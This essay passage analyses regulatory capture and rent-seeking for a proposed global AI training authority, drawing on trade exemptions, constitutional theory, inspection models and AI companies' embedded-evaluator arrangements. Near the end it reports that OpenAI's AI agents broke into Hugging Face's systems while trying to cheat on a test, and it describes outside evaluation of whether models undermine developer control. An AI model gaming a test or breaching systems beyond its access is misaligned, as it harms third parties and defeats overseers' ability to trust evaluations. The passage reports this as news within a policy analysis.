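Two real exemption systems show what the models leave out. The first is part of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill soil pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. The treaty required the United States to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical uses". *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, from the American environmental group NRDC, says that governments and observers had expected these exceptions to be tiny.

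They weren't. *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* lists what the United States requested and received, as a percentage of its 1991 baseline:

| Year | Requested | Authorized | Authorized as share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 95% |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 91% |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 90% |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 86% |

The other parties to the treaty thus approved most of every request. Growers did not have to persuade them directly, because the applicant was in effect a national government. Each year, according to Vegetable Growers News (2007), the US government listed the uses it considered critical, the amounts needed and the progress of the search for alternatives, and sent the list to a technical committee for evaluation.

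High approval rates don't prove capture, because the growers may have needed the chemical. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* found that, for Californian strawberries, alternatives may have arrived sooner and reduced harvests less than expected. That suggests some exemptions were too generous. But it also found that California's rules restricted several alternatives and that new crop diseases unexpectedly slowed the switch.

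The exemptions shrank by more than half in four years. Because they expired annually, growers had to keep making their case as substitutes improved. The drawback was how long the process lasted. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* shows that the agency was still issuing a rule on exemptions for 2016. The treaty's technical panel was still evaluating requests from governments in 2024.

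### Tariffs on Chinese goods

The second system let officials at the US Trade Representative's office exempt particular imports from the tariffs that the Trump administration imposed on China from July 2018. The tariffs eventually covered almost all of $550 billion in annual imports, according to ProMarket. Reason reported that companies filed 7,015 exemption requests and won 1,022 of them, or 14.6%.

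Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared these decisions with the companies' political donations. Portside's *Firms That Donated to Republican Party Avoided Tariffs in Trump First Term* reports approval rates of about 18.5% for significant donors to the Republicans, who held the presidency, and about 11.2% for significant donors to the Democrats. Companies that reported more spending on lobbying also had higher approval rates.

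The lower rate for Democratic donors is the most informative result. If donations only bought a company a meeting to explain its problem, giving to the opposition might not help its application but shouldn't hurt it. Fotak and colleagues therefore interpret the pattern as an exchange of favours. The raw rates alone can't establish this, because a company's industry might affect both its donations and the strength of its case. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues add that applications that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed, and that their findings cover a single administration.

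For an exemption worth $10 million, a rise in the chance of approval from 14.6% to 18.5% is worth $390,000. If donations caused the rise, a company with ten such requests could gain $3.9 million from the same political connections. But many of the donations were made before the tariffs, so they shouldn't all be counted as spending on exemptions.

### How the design of an exemption changes the waste

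The more discretion an official has, the more a firm may gain by courting that official. In Tullock's model, clear criteria that reduced r from 1 to 0.5 would halve the waste. But the choice of criteria matters, as Krueger's factories show. If an AI authority gave out training permits in proportion to the chips each firm owned, firms would buy chips and leave them idle. Requiring firms to pass difficult safety tests would at least direct some of their spending towards something useful. Hillman and Ursprung also cite work by Roger Congleton suggesting that a committee attracts less rent-seeking than a single official does. This is relevant to the MIRI draft, which lets any Council member veto an exemption.

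In a model by Leppala, granting exemptions to several winners lowers the share of the rents that contestants use up but raises their total effort. If the rents doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion and spending rose from $8 billion to $10 billion, the share used up would fall from 80% to 50%, but the waste would grow by $2 billion. Granting no exemptions avoids the contest over who gets one, and Krueger pointed out that a complete ban on an import can be better than a quota for this reason. However, nobody then gets the benefits of a justified exception. Reserving the exemption for one chosen firm also prevents a contest, but it builds the favouritism into the rule.

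In Krueger's analysis, a tariff is better than a quota because anyone who pays the tariff may import, so there are no licences to compete for. An authority could also charge for exemptions. Charging makes sense where every unit does about the same harm, as with a tonne of methyl bromide. But a fee would be a poor way to choose who may train a dangerous AI model, because the highest bidder may not be the safest.

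**Repeat applications.** In the simplest version of the model, making firms reapply doesn't change their total spending. Five firms would spend $8 billion on one exemption worth $10 billion over ten years, or $800 million a year on ten annual exemptions worth $1 billion each. Real applications have fixed costs, so annual renewal probably wastes more. But it may favour the previous winner, who already knows the officials, which would reduce spending by discouraging rivals. Rivals who meet every year might also learn to spend less, although Sheremeta found no significant difference between experiments with fixed and changing opponents. One advantage of annual renewal is that it gives the authority a regular chance to withdraw an exemption, whereas ending a permanent one means overcoming the holder's opposition.

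## Constitutional arguments about many factions and uncertain founders

Treaty drafters could also try to prevent capture at the founding, before the authority has any exemptions to grant. Constitutional theorists have offered two reasons to think this could work even if officials and lobbyists stay selfish. A large enough political body may contain too many competing groups for any one to take control, and founders who can't tell how the rules will affect them may choose fair ones out of self-interest.

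### Madison's large republic

James Madison published *The Federalist 10* in a New York newspaper in November 1787, while Americans were debating whether to adopt their constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, either a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought factions were permanent because free people will disagree and own different kinds and amounts of property, so creditors quarrel with debtors and farmers with manufacturers. He warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm," so he didn't rely on wise leaders to settle these quarrels.

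A constitution therefore has to limit what factions can do. Madison's case that a large republic does this better than a small one depends on four premises:

- A minority faction can obstruct the government, but the majority will vote down its plans.
- The main danger is a faction that includes a majority, since it can win the votes.
- A larger country contains a greater variety of interests, so any single interest is less likely to include a majority.
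- If a majority does share an unjust aim, its members will find it harder to discover each other and act together in a larger country.

Suppose 6 million of a state's 10 million people want to cancel their debts, so they can outvote their creditors. If the state joins a union of 100 million people and few of the others are in debt, the same 6 million are only 6% of the voters. Madison named the abolition of debts as a project that might spread through one state but not the whole union.

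He also expected large electorates to choose better representatives, because they have more good candidates and are harder to trick. This wouldn't help the MIRI authority, whose officials would be unelected. But the argument from variety seems to favour a world body, since no country contains as many different interests as the world.

### Why variety may not be enough

Madison's first premise is the weakest. In Olson's account, a majority whose members each lose very little may never organize to vote a favour down. An exemption that costs each person $2 will alarm hardly anyone, while an attempt by debtors to cancel all debts will alarm every creditor. The large country in Madison's fourth premise makes this problem worse, because its size also makes it harder for people to find each other when they want to stop an injustice.

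Factions can also trade votes. For example, five groups might each want a favour worth $5 billion to them. Each favour costs $6 billion, split equally among the five, so every group pays $1.2 billion per favour. Any three groups can form a majority and approve their own three favours. Each of them then gains $1.4 billion, while the two groups left out lose $3.6 billion each. If alliances shift until all five favours are approved, each group will have paid $6 billion for something worth $5 billion, so all of them end up poorer even though no faction has dominated.

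Tullock and his fellow economist James Buchanan made this point in *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They concluded that groups with equal power will still exploit one another, and that equality only spreads the costs more evenly. They also described a spiral in which one group wins a special favour, others see that lobbying works, and the government grows as it satisfies them all.

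A world authority that ruled only on AI training would probably attract few factions. Madison's republic decided on taxes, tariffs and debts, so nearly everyone had a stake in its decisions, and those stakes differed. The MIRI authority would mainly hear from a few developers, chip manufacturers and governments. Extending its territory to the whole world would add billions of people to protect but few organized interests.

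Its Executive Council would begin with two members. Madison thought faction had no cure in a society small enough for its citizens to govern in person, and a council of two governments is very small. Each government could veto favours for the other's companies, but the two could also agree to approve both sets of favours at everyone else's expense.

### Lobbies that cancel each other out

Well-organized rivals may do better at keeping policy neutral. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a paper on tariffs that appeared in a journal in 1994, modelled several industry lobbies that compete to influence one government. Economists call this situation *common agency*, because several principals share an agent. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy. The government then picks the policy that maximizes

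G = C + aW

where C is the total of the contributions, W is the welfare of voters, and a is the weight that the government gives to welfare.

Suppose an established AI developer wants a lower cap on training and a newcomer wants a higher one. Each would gain $3 billion if it got its way and lose $5 billion if its rival did. The public would be slightly better off if the cap stayed the same. Each firm offers the official favours worth $3 billion for leaving the cap alone, or $6 billion for moving it the way the firm wants.

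The official can collect $6 billion from any of the three choices, so even a slight concern for the public is enough to keep the cap where it is. But either firm would lose money if it stopped paying. If the newcomer withdrew its offer, the official would get $6 billion for lowering the cap and only $3 billion for leaving it alone. The newcomer would save $3 billion but lose $5 billion.

The final policy is the same as if nobody had lobbied, but the firms are $6 billion poorer. Grossman and Helpman's model has a similar result for tariffs: if every citizen belonged to some industry's lobby, the lobbies would cancel each other out and leave free trade, but they would all still have to pay. Someone who examined only an authority's decisions would see no sign of the payments. The official would also have a reason to keep the question open, since a permanent settlement would end the payments.

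The evidence for the model comes from trade policy. *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (1999) found that American import barriers in 1983 broadly fit the model's predictions, but that the government appeared to give voters' welfare many times more weight than contributions. The high weight on welfare is encouraging, although an unelected official might give it less. *Selling 'Protection for Sale'* is more sceptical and argues that the wider body of trade theory that includes the model looks inconsistent with reality.

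In a separate paper with the same main title, *Protection for Sale*, Song (2008) objected that the model gives lobbies complete control of the agenda and ignores the steps by which a proposal becomes law. Those steps would matter in the MIRI draft, because a lobby would have to influence both the Technical Body's staff, who write the proposals, and the governments that can veto them. This could make lobbying less profitable, or it could let more people sell their influence over the proposals.

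### Does world scale make capture worse?

In *Does Globalization Require Global Government?*, the economist Peter Leeson divides the costs of government into three kinds: the costs of agreeing on rules and putting up with unwelcome decisions, the cost of enforcement, and the harm done by lobbying and self-serving rulers. He expects all three to be very high for a world state. An industry would spend huge sums to win a worldwide monopoly, and voters would be too remote from their representatives to watch them. A second legislative chamber could make lobbying harder, but it would also make useful laws harder to pass.

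Leeson weighs these drawbacks against the benefit of enforcing contracts between traders in different countries. He thinks this benefit would be small, because private arbitrators already do the job well. Nearly 1,500 parties from more than 115 countries used the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration service in 2001, and the Chamber estimates that losing parties voluntarily carry out over 90% of its decisions.

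Private arbitration works for merchants who have agreed to it and want to keep doing business. It doesn't protect people who never signed a contract with an AI developer but would die if the developer's system went wrong. Leeson's estimate of the benefits therefore doesn't apply to a rule against catastrophe, though his account of the costs still might.

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, worries more about the loss of other safeguards than about lobbyists. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that voters already know little about their own governments and would know even less about a world government. They couldn't escape it by moving, and it would have no competitors to learn from. He has little faith in constitutional limits, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all expanded over time, and crises tend to speed up that growth.

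Somin also fears dictatorship. He writes that a 1% annual risk adds up to 37% over a century, but 37% is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for that long. The cumulative risk is about 63%, so his assumption supports his argument more strongly than he realizes.

The best reply to both is that they attack a general world state, whereas a single-purpose authority would be much smaller. Leeson himself says that lobbying grows with a government's scope as well as its size. Buchanan and Tullock expected less lobbying where a government does only a few things that affect everyone alike. The economist Kevin Hassett, in *Towards an Optimal Governing Area*, argues that the scale of a problem should determine the scale of the government that handles it, which would justify a world body for a danger to the whole world. Even Somin accepts that a few major powers can cooperate on global problems, and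 the MIRI Council would start as an agreement between two of them.

A narrow mandate would reduce the number of favours on offer, but it wouldn't make each one less valuable. A training permit that excluded rivals everywhere would be worth more than one that excluded them in a single country. The mandate might also widen over time. Hassett notes that central governments drift from their original purposes, and he compares international bodies to cartels that let governments avoid competing with each other. The reply is therefore a better answer to Somin's fear of an all-powerful state than to Leeson's prediction about lobbying.

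### Choosing rules without knowing who will win

Buchanan and Tullock looked for protection in the rules for making decisions. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of their book, they asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If any resident of a town could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense, the town would repair far too many streets. Requiring more people to agree reduces *external costs*, the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. These costs reach zero when everyone must agree, since nobody will consent to be harmed.

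But agreement takes time and bargaining, and these *decision costs* rise steeply near unanimity. A group that needs all of its members can't ignore one who makes unreasonable demands, as it could if it needed only some of them, so it faces the holdouts that Olson described. Buchanan and Tullock note in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that a dictatorship would be the most efficient arrangement if decision costs were all that mattered.

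A rational member wants the rule with the lowest total cost. The table below uses invented numbers for a council of ten.

| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 125 |
| 6 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 76 |
| 7 | 15 | 14 | **29** | 59 |
| 8 | 9 | 22 | 31 | **49** |
| 9 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 52 |
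| 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The best choice is to require seven votes with the original costs, and eight if the group's decisions could do three times as much harm. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. They thought people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and less demanding rules for routine public services.

A world authority would need different voting rules for different decisions. Letting any member veto exemptions protects the others from favouritism, but a veto over inspections or penalties would let cheats block action against themselves. Requiring unanimity can also weaken a common standard until nobody objects to it, a complaint critics have made about the Basel Committee's rules for banks.

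People will agree on a rule more easily if they don't know whether they will usually be on the winning side. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that people who want to rig the rules have to predict which issues will arise, how a fair rule would settle those issues, and which other rule would serve their own interests better. Their gain has to outweigh the damage the rigged rule does to them on other issues, and everyone else has to accept the rigged rule. Buchanan and Tullock thought these last two conditions would usually fail.

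Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later called this condition the *veil of uncertainty*, and in 1985 they explained how a rule's design affects that uncertainty. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the price support for milk but might accept a rule against political interference in all prices, because its overall effect on the farmer is harder to predict. The effects of a rule that lasts for decades are also harder to predict than those of a one-year rule. People who are unsure of their future position will try above all to avoid disaster. They would reject a lottery that let one citizen decide whom to imprison, even if everyone had the same chance of winning.

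John Rawls's better-known *veil of ignorance* is a thought experiment in which the American philosopher asked people to choose principles of justice as if they knew nothing about their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes such imagined viewpoints as a basis for judging and justifying moral rules. Buchanan relied instead on uncertainty that people really have, as a contributor to the online forum Liberty Matters (2013) explains. An Econlib blog post gives his standard example, the rules on liability for accidents. Drivers know their own income and health but not whether they will someday injure somebody or be injured, so they can all favour a fair rule without pretending to be someone else.

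The argument relies on real uncertainty, and people may not have enough of it. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that a dominant group that cared only about its economic interests would never choose to give weaker groups an equal part in government. They said their analysis had little relevance for a society with such a group and permanent divisions.

### The United Nations and the nuclear treaty

The founders of the United Nations knew which states were dominant. The Charter of 1945 names five permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto any non-procedural decision. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the veto reduced each permanent member's external costs from the Council's decisions to zero and left all other states exposed to such costs. Australia led smaller states in trying to restrict the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter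 in front of them to show what would happen if they refused to accept it, and the veto survived. Requiring everyone's consent gave the smaller states little protection, because they needed the great powers in the organization more than the great powers needed them.

The founders were less sure how the veto would work in practice. China's seat passed in 1971 from the government in Taiwan to the communist government in Beijing, which few of them could have expected. But each of the five permanent members knew it would have a veto, and that was enough to make the rule attractive.

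The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, without naming the states that may keep nuclear weapons. By the time governments signed the treaty, that date had passed and everyone knew that exactly five countries qualified. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could not join as a nuclear-weapon state.

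Most countries joined anyway because they wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, and because the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament talks and share peaceful technology. A rule that openly favours its founders may therefore be better for others than no rule. But the favoured states can protect their advantage, because every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve any amendment.

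### What the founders of an AI authority would know

The MIRI draft resembles both foundings. It gives the United States and China the first seats on the Council, and it lets people keep using models they trained before the treaty, much as the nuclear treaty let five states keep their bombs. Companies might overtake one another during the negotiations, but their governments would know which countries had the leading companies and the largest stocks of chips.

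Founders would be more uncertain about how inspection rules would affect them. The United States and China could each expect to accuse the other of cheating at some point and to be accused itself. Like Buchanan's drivers, they would have good reason to agree on fair standards of evidence and protection for trade secrets. A country with no large computing clusters, by contrast, would know that inspectors were unlikely to visit it. The founders would probably settle on procedures that are fairly balanced between the leading states and a distribution of seats and permits that favours those states over everyone else.

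The terms a government will accept also depend on how dangerous it believes superintelligence is. It may accept equal limits if it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, because then it has no lead worth protecting. A government that expects to control the technology would be giving up a large advantage, so it would demand more in return.

**Delayed entry into force.** The American constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise can't be sure they will receive it. An AI treaty could similarly take effect years after governments sign it, when the leaders might be different. But the catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent might happen during a delay that long. If the treaty also spared existing models, developers would rush to train new ones before it took effect.

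**General wording.** In 1998, Buchanan and Roger Congleton proposed that a majority should be able to vote only on policies that pass a test of generality. Another contributor to Liberty Matters describes the test as ruling out measures that benefit one party or a small group at the expense of others. It would exclude a permit for a single named firm, but it is less useful against a rule that names no one and still has obvious winners. The nuclear treaty's definition shows how easily a date can identify those winners. A cap that applies only to new training runs would likewise spare the owners of old models without naming them.

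A sunset clause limits the harm from a rigged rule, but it also makes the rule easier to rig. Brennan and Buchanan's argument depends on rules lasting so long that nobody can predict who will benefit, and a government can guess fairly well who will benefit over the next five years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a longer interval, with members required to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons got new promises on disarmament in return, but they gave up their chance to let the treaty lapse, and the five nuclear-weapon states kept their status.

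## Models and inspection records on who controls the evidence

A treaty with fair rules can still produce unfair decisions if the officials who apply it see only what someone wants to show them. To limit AI training, an authority has to learn how many chips a company owns, what it did with them and how dangerous the resulting model is. The company usually knows this better than any inspector. *Informational capture* is influence over a regulator through control of the evidence it receives. It can happen to honest officials, without bribes or threats.

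### What it takes to make an inspector report

In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of capture with three levels: an authority, an inspector and a firm. The inspector sometimes finds proof of something the firm wants to hide, and can either report it or claim to have found nothing. The firm gains if the inspector stays silent, so it will offer the inspector part of that gain. Stigler and Peltzman had said little about what happens inside an agency. Dal Bó uses a similar three-level model to fill that gap in his review of research on capture.

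If hiding the proof saves the firm S, and a fraction k of that can reach the inspector, the reward R for reporting must satisfy

R > k × S

When hiding a violation saves $3 billion and 0.1% of that can reach the inspector, the reward for finding proof must exceed $3 million. The authority pays only when an inspector finds proof, so if one inspection in 100 does, the average cost is about $30,000 per inspection.

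Nobody can measure k, though. A bribe has to pass through hidden accounts, but a well-paid job after the inspector leaves the authority is often legal. If 1% of the savings could reach the inspector through such a job, the reward for honest reporting would have to exceed $30 million. Banning these jobs for a few years after inspectors leave would reduce the reward needed.

The authority can also reduce what a firm gains by hiding evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature pays a firm whose true costs it doesn't know. A fixed price lets an efficient firm keep whatever it saves, so the firm profits if the legislature thinks its costs are high. Repaying actual costs removes most of that profit. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the legislature should lean towards repaying costs when capture is a danger, even though the firm then has less reason to be efficient. An AI authority could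 similarly keep its exemptions small and short. If hiding a bad test result saved only $300 million, a reward of just over $300,000 would be enough.

The model assumes that the inspector can hide proof but can't forge it. A real inspector who could earn $3 million by reporting a violation might invent one, or demand money from an innocent firm. The model also assumes that the authority at the top wants the truth. A government on the Executive Council might prefer not to know that its own leading company is cheating.

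### Advice from people with a stake

When no proof exists, the authority has to rely on expert opinion. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem in 1982. Economists call the expert's claims *cheap talk*, because the expert gives up nothing by making them and the listener can't check them.

Suppose the highest safe cap on AI training is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 on some scale, and only the developer knows what it is. The authority wants to set the cap at that level, but the developer wants it 10 points higher. If the authority believed the developer's number, the developer would report a number 10 points too high. If the authority then subtracted 10 to correct for this, the developer would report one 20 points too high.

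The authority can still believe a vaguer message. At best, the developer can credibly report whether the safe level is above or below 30. The authority then sets the cap at the middle of that range, 15 or 65. A developer who knows that the safe level is exactly 30 wants a cap of 40, which is 25 points from both choices, so it gains nothing by lying. If the developer wanted a cap only 2.5 points too high, it could credibly report which of four ranges contains the safe level. If it wanted a cap 25 or more points too high, the authority should ignore its report.

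Distrust can hurt both sides. When the safe level is 35, the authority sets the cap at 65, which is dangerous and higher than the 45 the developer wanted.

A second expert with the opposite bias can help the authority, and so can evidence it can check. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a sceptical regulator may learn a great deal from a firm that can withhold results but can't fake them. The regulator assumes the worst about anything missing, so a firm with bad results publishes them to avoid the suspicion that they are even worse. But this works only if the regulator knows which tests the firm ran.

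### Burying the regulator in paper

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described the opposite tactic in 2010. A well-funded company can file so much technical material that officials spend their time answering it, while groups with less money give up trying to follow the debate. This works because American agencies must consider the public comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore a serious objection. Agencies also don't limit the length of comments, as courts do with lawyers' arguments.

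Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

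Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work either. More than half of the commenters Tran and colleagues checked for self-citation cited their own work at least once, but 38 organizations accounted for 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. They conclude that public comments alone provide little support for the idea that industry captures regulators with information.

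That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but the study is a weak test of Wagner's argument. She was concerned about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers also excluded reports and other material attached to comments, as well as mass campaigns of near-identical letters, although AI can now easily vary the wording. They couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule. Companies can also reach officials through private meetings, which leave no public comment to count.

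### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

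Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false sensor readings triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to make the software seem unimportant. In a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

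Those pilots weren't acting as delegated certifiers, but delegation left the FAA with fewer chances to discover the change itself. A congressional committee also found cases in which authorized Boeing employees knew of a problem and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the firm already controlled the inspectors' salaries and promotions, so it didn't need a hidden way to reward silence.

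An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was sound, and flying had become far safer over the decades in which the FAA used it. Boeing's engineers also understood the plane better than anyone else. But a panel of international aviation regulators found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees and forbade their managers to interfere with them. An AI authority would probably face the same shortage of experts, since few people outside the leading companies have trained a very large model.

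### Intelligence from member states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors, who check that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For decades they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting. The agency has no spies, so it began using more intelligence from member states.

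This has helped it find things inspectors would otherwise have missed. In 1993, American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites in North Korea helped persuade the agency's board to demand access. Inspectors can also test what they receive. In March 2003, the agency's director general told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fake. The United States, which had supplied the documents, still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

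The agency is much less protected when a government withholds evidence. Israeli planes destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the agency didn't receive American intelligence about it until April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site. Secrecy also makes it harder for the accused to reply. The agency received documents about suspected weapons work in Iran, which Iran called forged. It couldn't always show Iran copies because the governments that supplied them wanted to protect their sources.

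The MIRI authority would probably need similar tips to find hidden chips. The United States and China would probably report each other's violations, but both might stay silent about a violation by a country they wanted to stay on good terms with. A smaller state with no satellites would find it hard to prove that either power was cheating.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies design and run many of the tests of their own models and decide what to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic highest overall and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Outsiders can test models too, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world.

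In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Such evaluators could follow a model through training and talk to the people building it. They could also see information that would be unsafe to publish and report their conclusions to the public.

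Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays it directly, although it said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That day more than 100 researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does, because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting.

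METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it has less financial reason to please Anthropic. But critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

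OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developers' control | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is smaller than METR had proposed |
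| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks without payment from the company. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and can request redactions before publication. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

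Both organizations kept the right to tell the public how these limits affected their work, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. This is the most valuable term in the agreements because, as in Milgrom and Roberts's argument, readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal. But evaluators can't report a refusal if they never knew what to ask for, which is why access to ordinary conversation matters. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, who said they feared it was retreating from its promise.

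OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of the restrictions obviously serve to protect OpenAI's trade secrets. The terms also let it hide embarrassing evidence, but they don't prove that it intends to.

Even with full access, inspectors could receive more material than they can analyse themselves. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, describes the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Wagner's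 problem can therefore arise even when nobody is trying to overwhelm the reader.

### When a government controls access

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models before release, under voluntary agreements. In late September 2026 the White House asked American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving the institute early access. The administration argued that the developers were American and that the United States should check their systems first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays British and American reports. The companies reportedly didn't object.

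*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that the institute said in a letter that month that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. By 12 October the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked by Bloomberg whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

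The block lasted only a few weeks, and there may have been a legitimate security reason for it. It still shows how quickly a government can cut off an outside inspector by asking a few companies to stop cooperating. The United States would have the same leverage over a world authority, and China would have it over evidence from its own companies. A treaty could turn voluntary access into a legal duty, which would at least make a refusal a violation. But North Korea had such a duty in 1993 and refused to let the IAEA inspect the two suspected waste sites.

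## Studies of officials who serve themselves and become a ruling group

The staff of a world authority would also control evidence, because they would know better than the governments above them what an inspection costs and what the inspectors found. They would also care about their own pay, status and job security. Zupan (2015), in *Rent-Seeking on the Supply Side of Politics*, uses the term "government self-capture" for insiders who turn public power to their own benefit, and complains that economists give far more attention to lobbyists. Self-capture can happen even if no company or state asks for a favour.

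### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

William Niskanen, an American economist and former Defense Department analyst, built the best-known model of a self-interested agency. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that an agency head wants the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even an official who only wants to do good needs money to do it. He expanded the model into a book in 1971.

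A company sells its product one unit at a time, so customers stop buying when another unit isn't worth the price. An agency offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole year's work for a single sum. If the agency has no rival, it can make the offer all or nothing, and the sponsor will accept any package worth at least what it costs.

Suppose that each inspection costs $60,000, and that the value of one more, in thousands of dollars, is

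100 − 2Q

where Q is the number of inspections so far. The sponsor would like to stop at 20, where another inspection is worth exactly what it costs. Those 20 are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million, a gain of $400,000. But 40 inspections are worth $2.4 million and cost $2.4 million, so the sponsor has no reason to prefer nothing at all. The agency therefore proposes 40 and doubles its budget, and the extra 20 inspections cancel the whole gain from the first 20.

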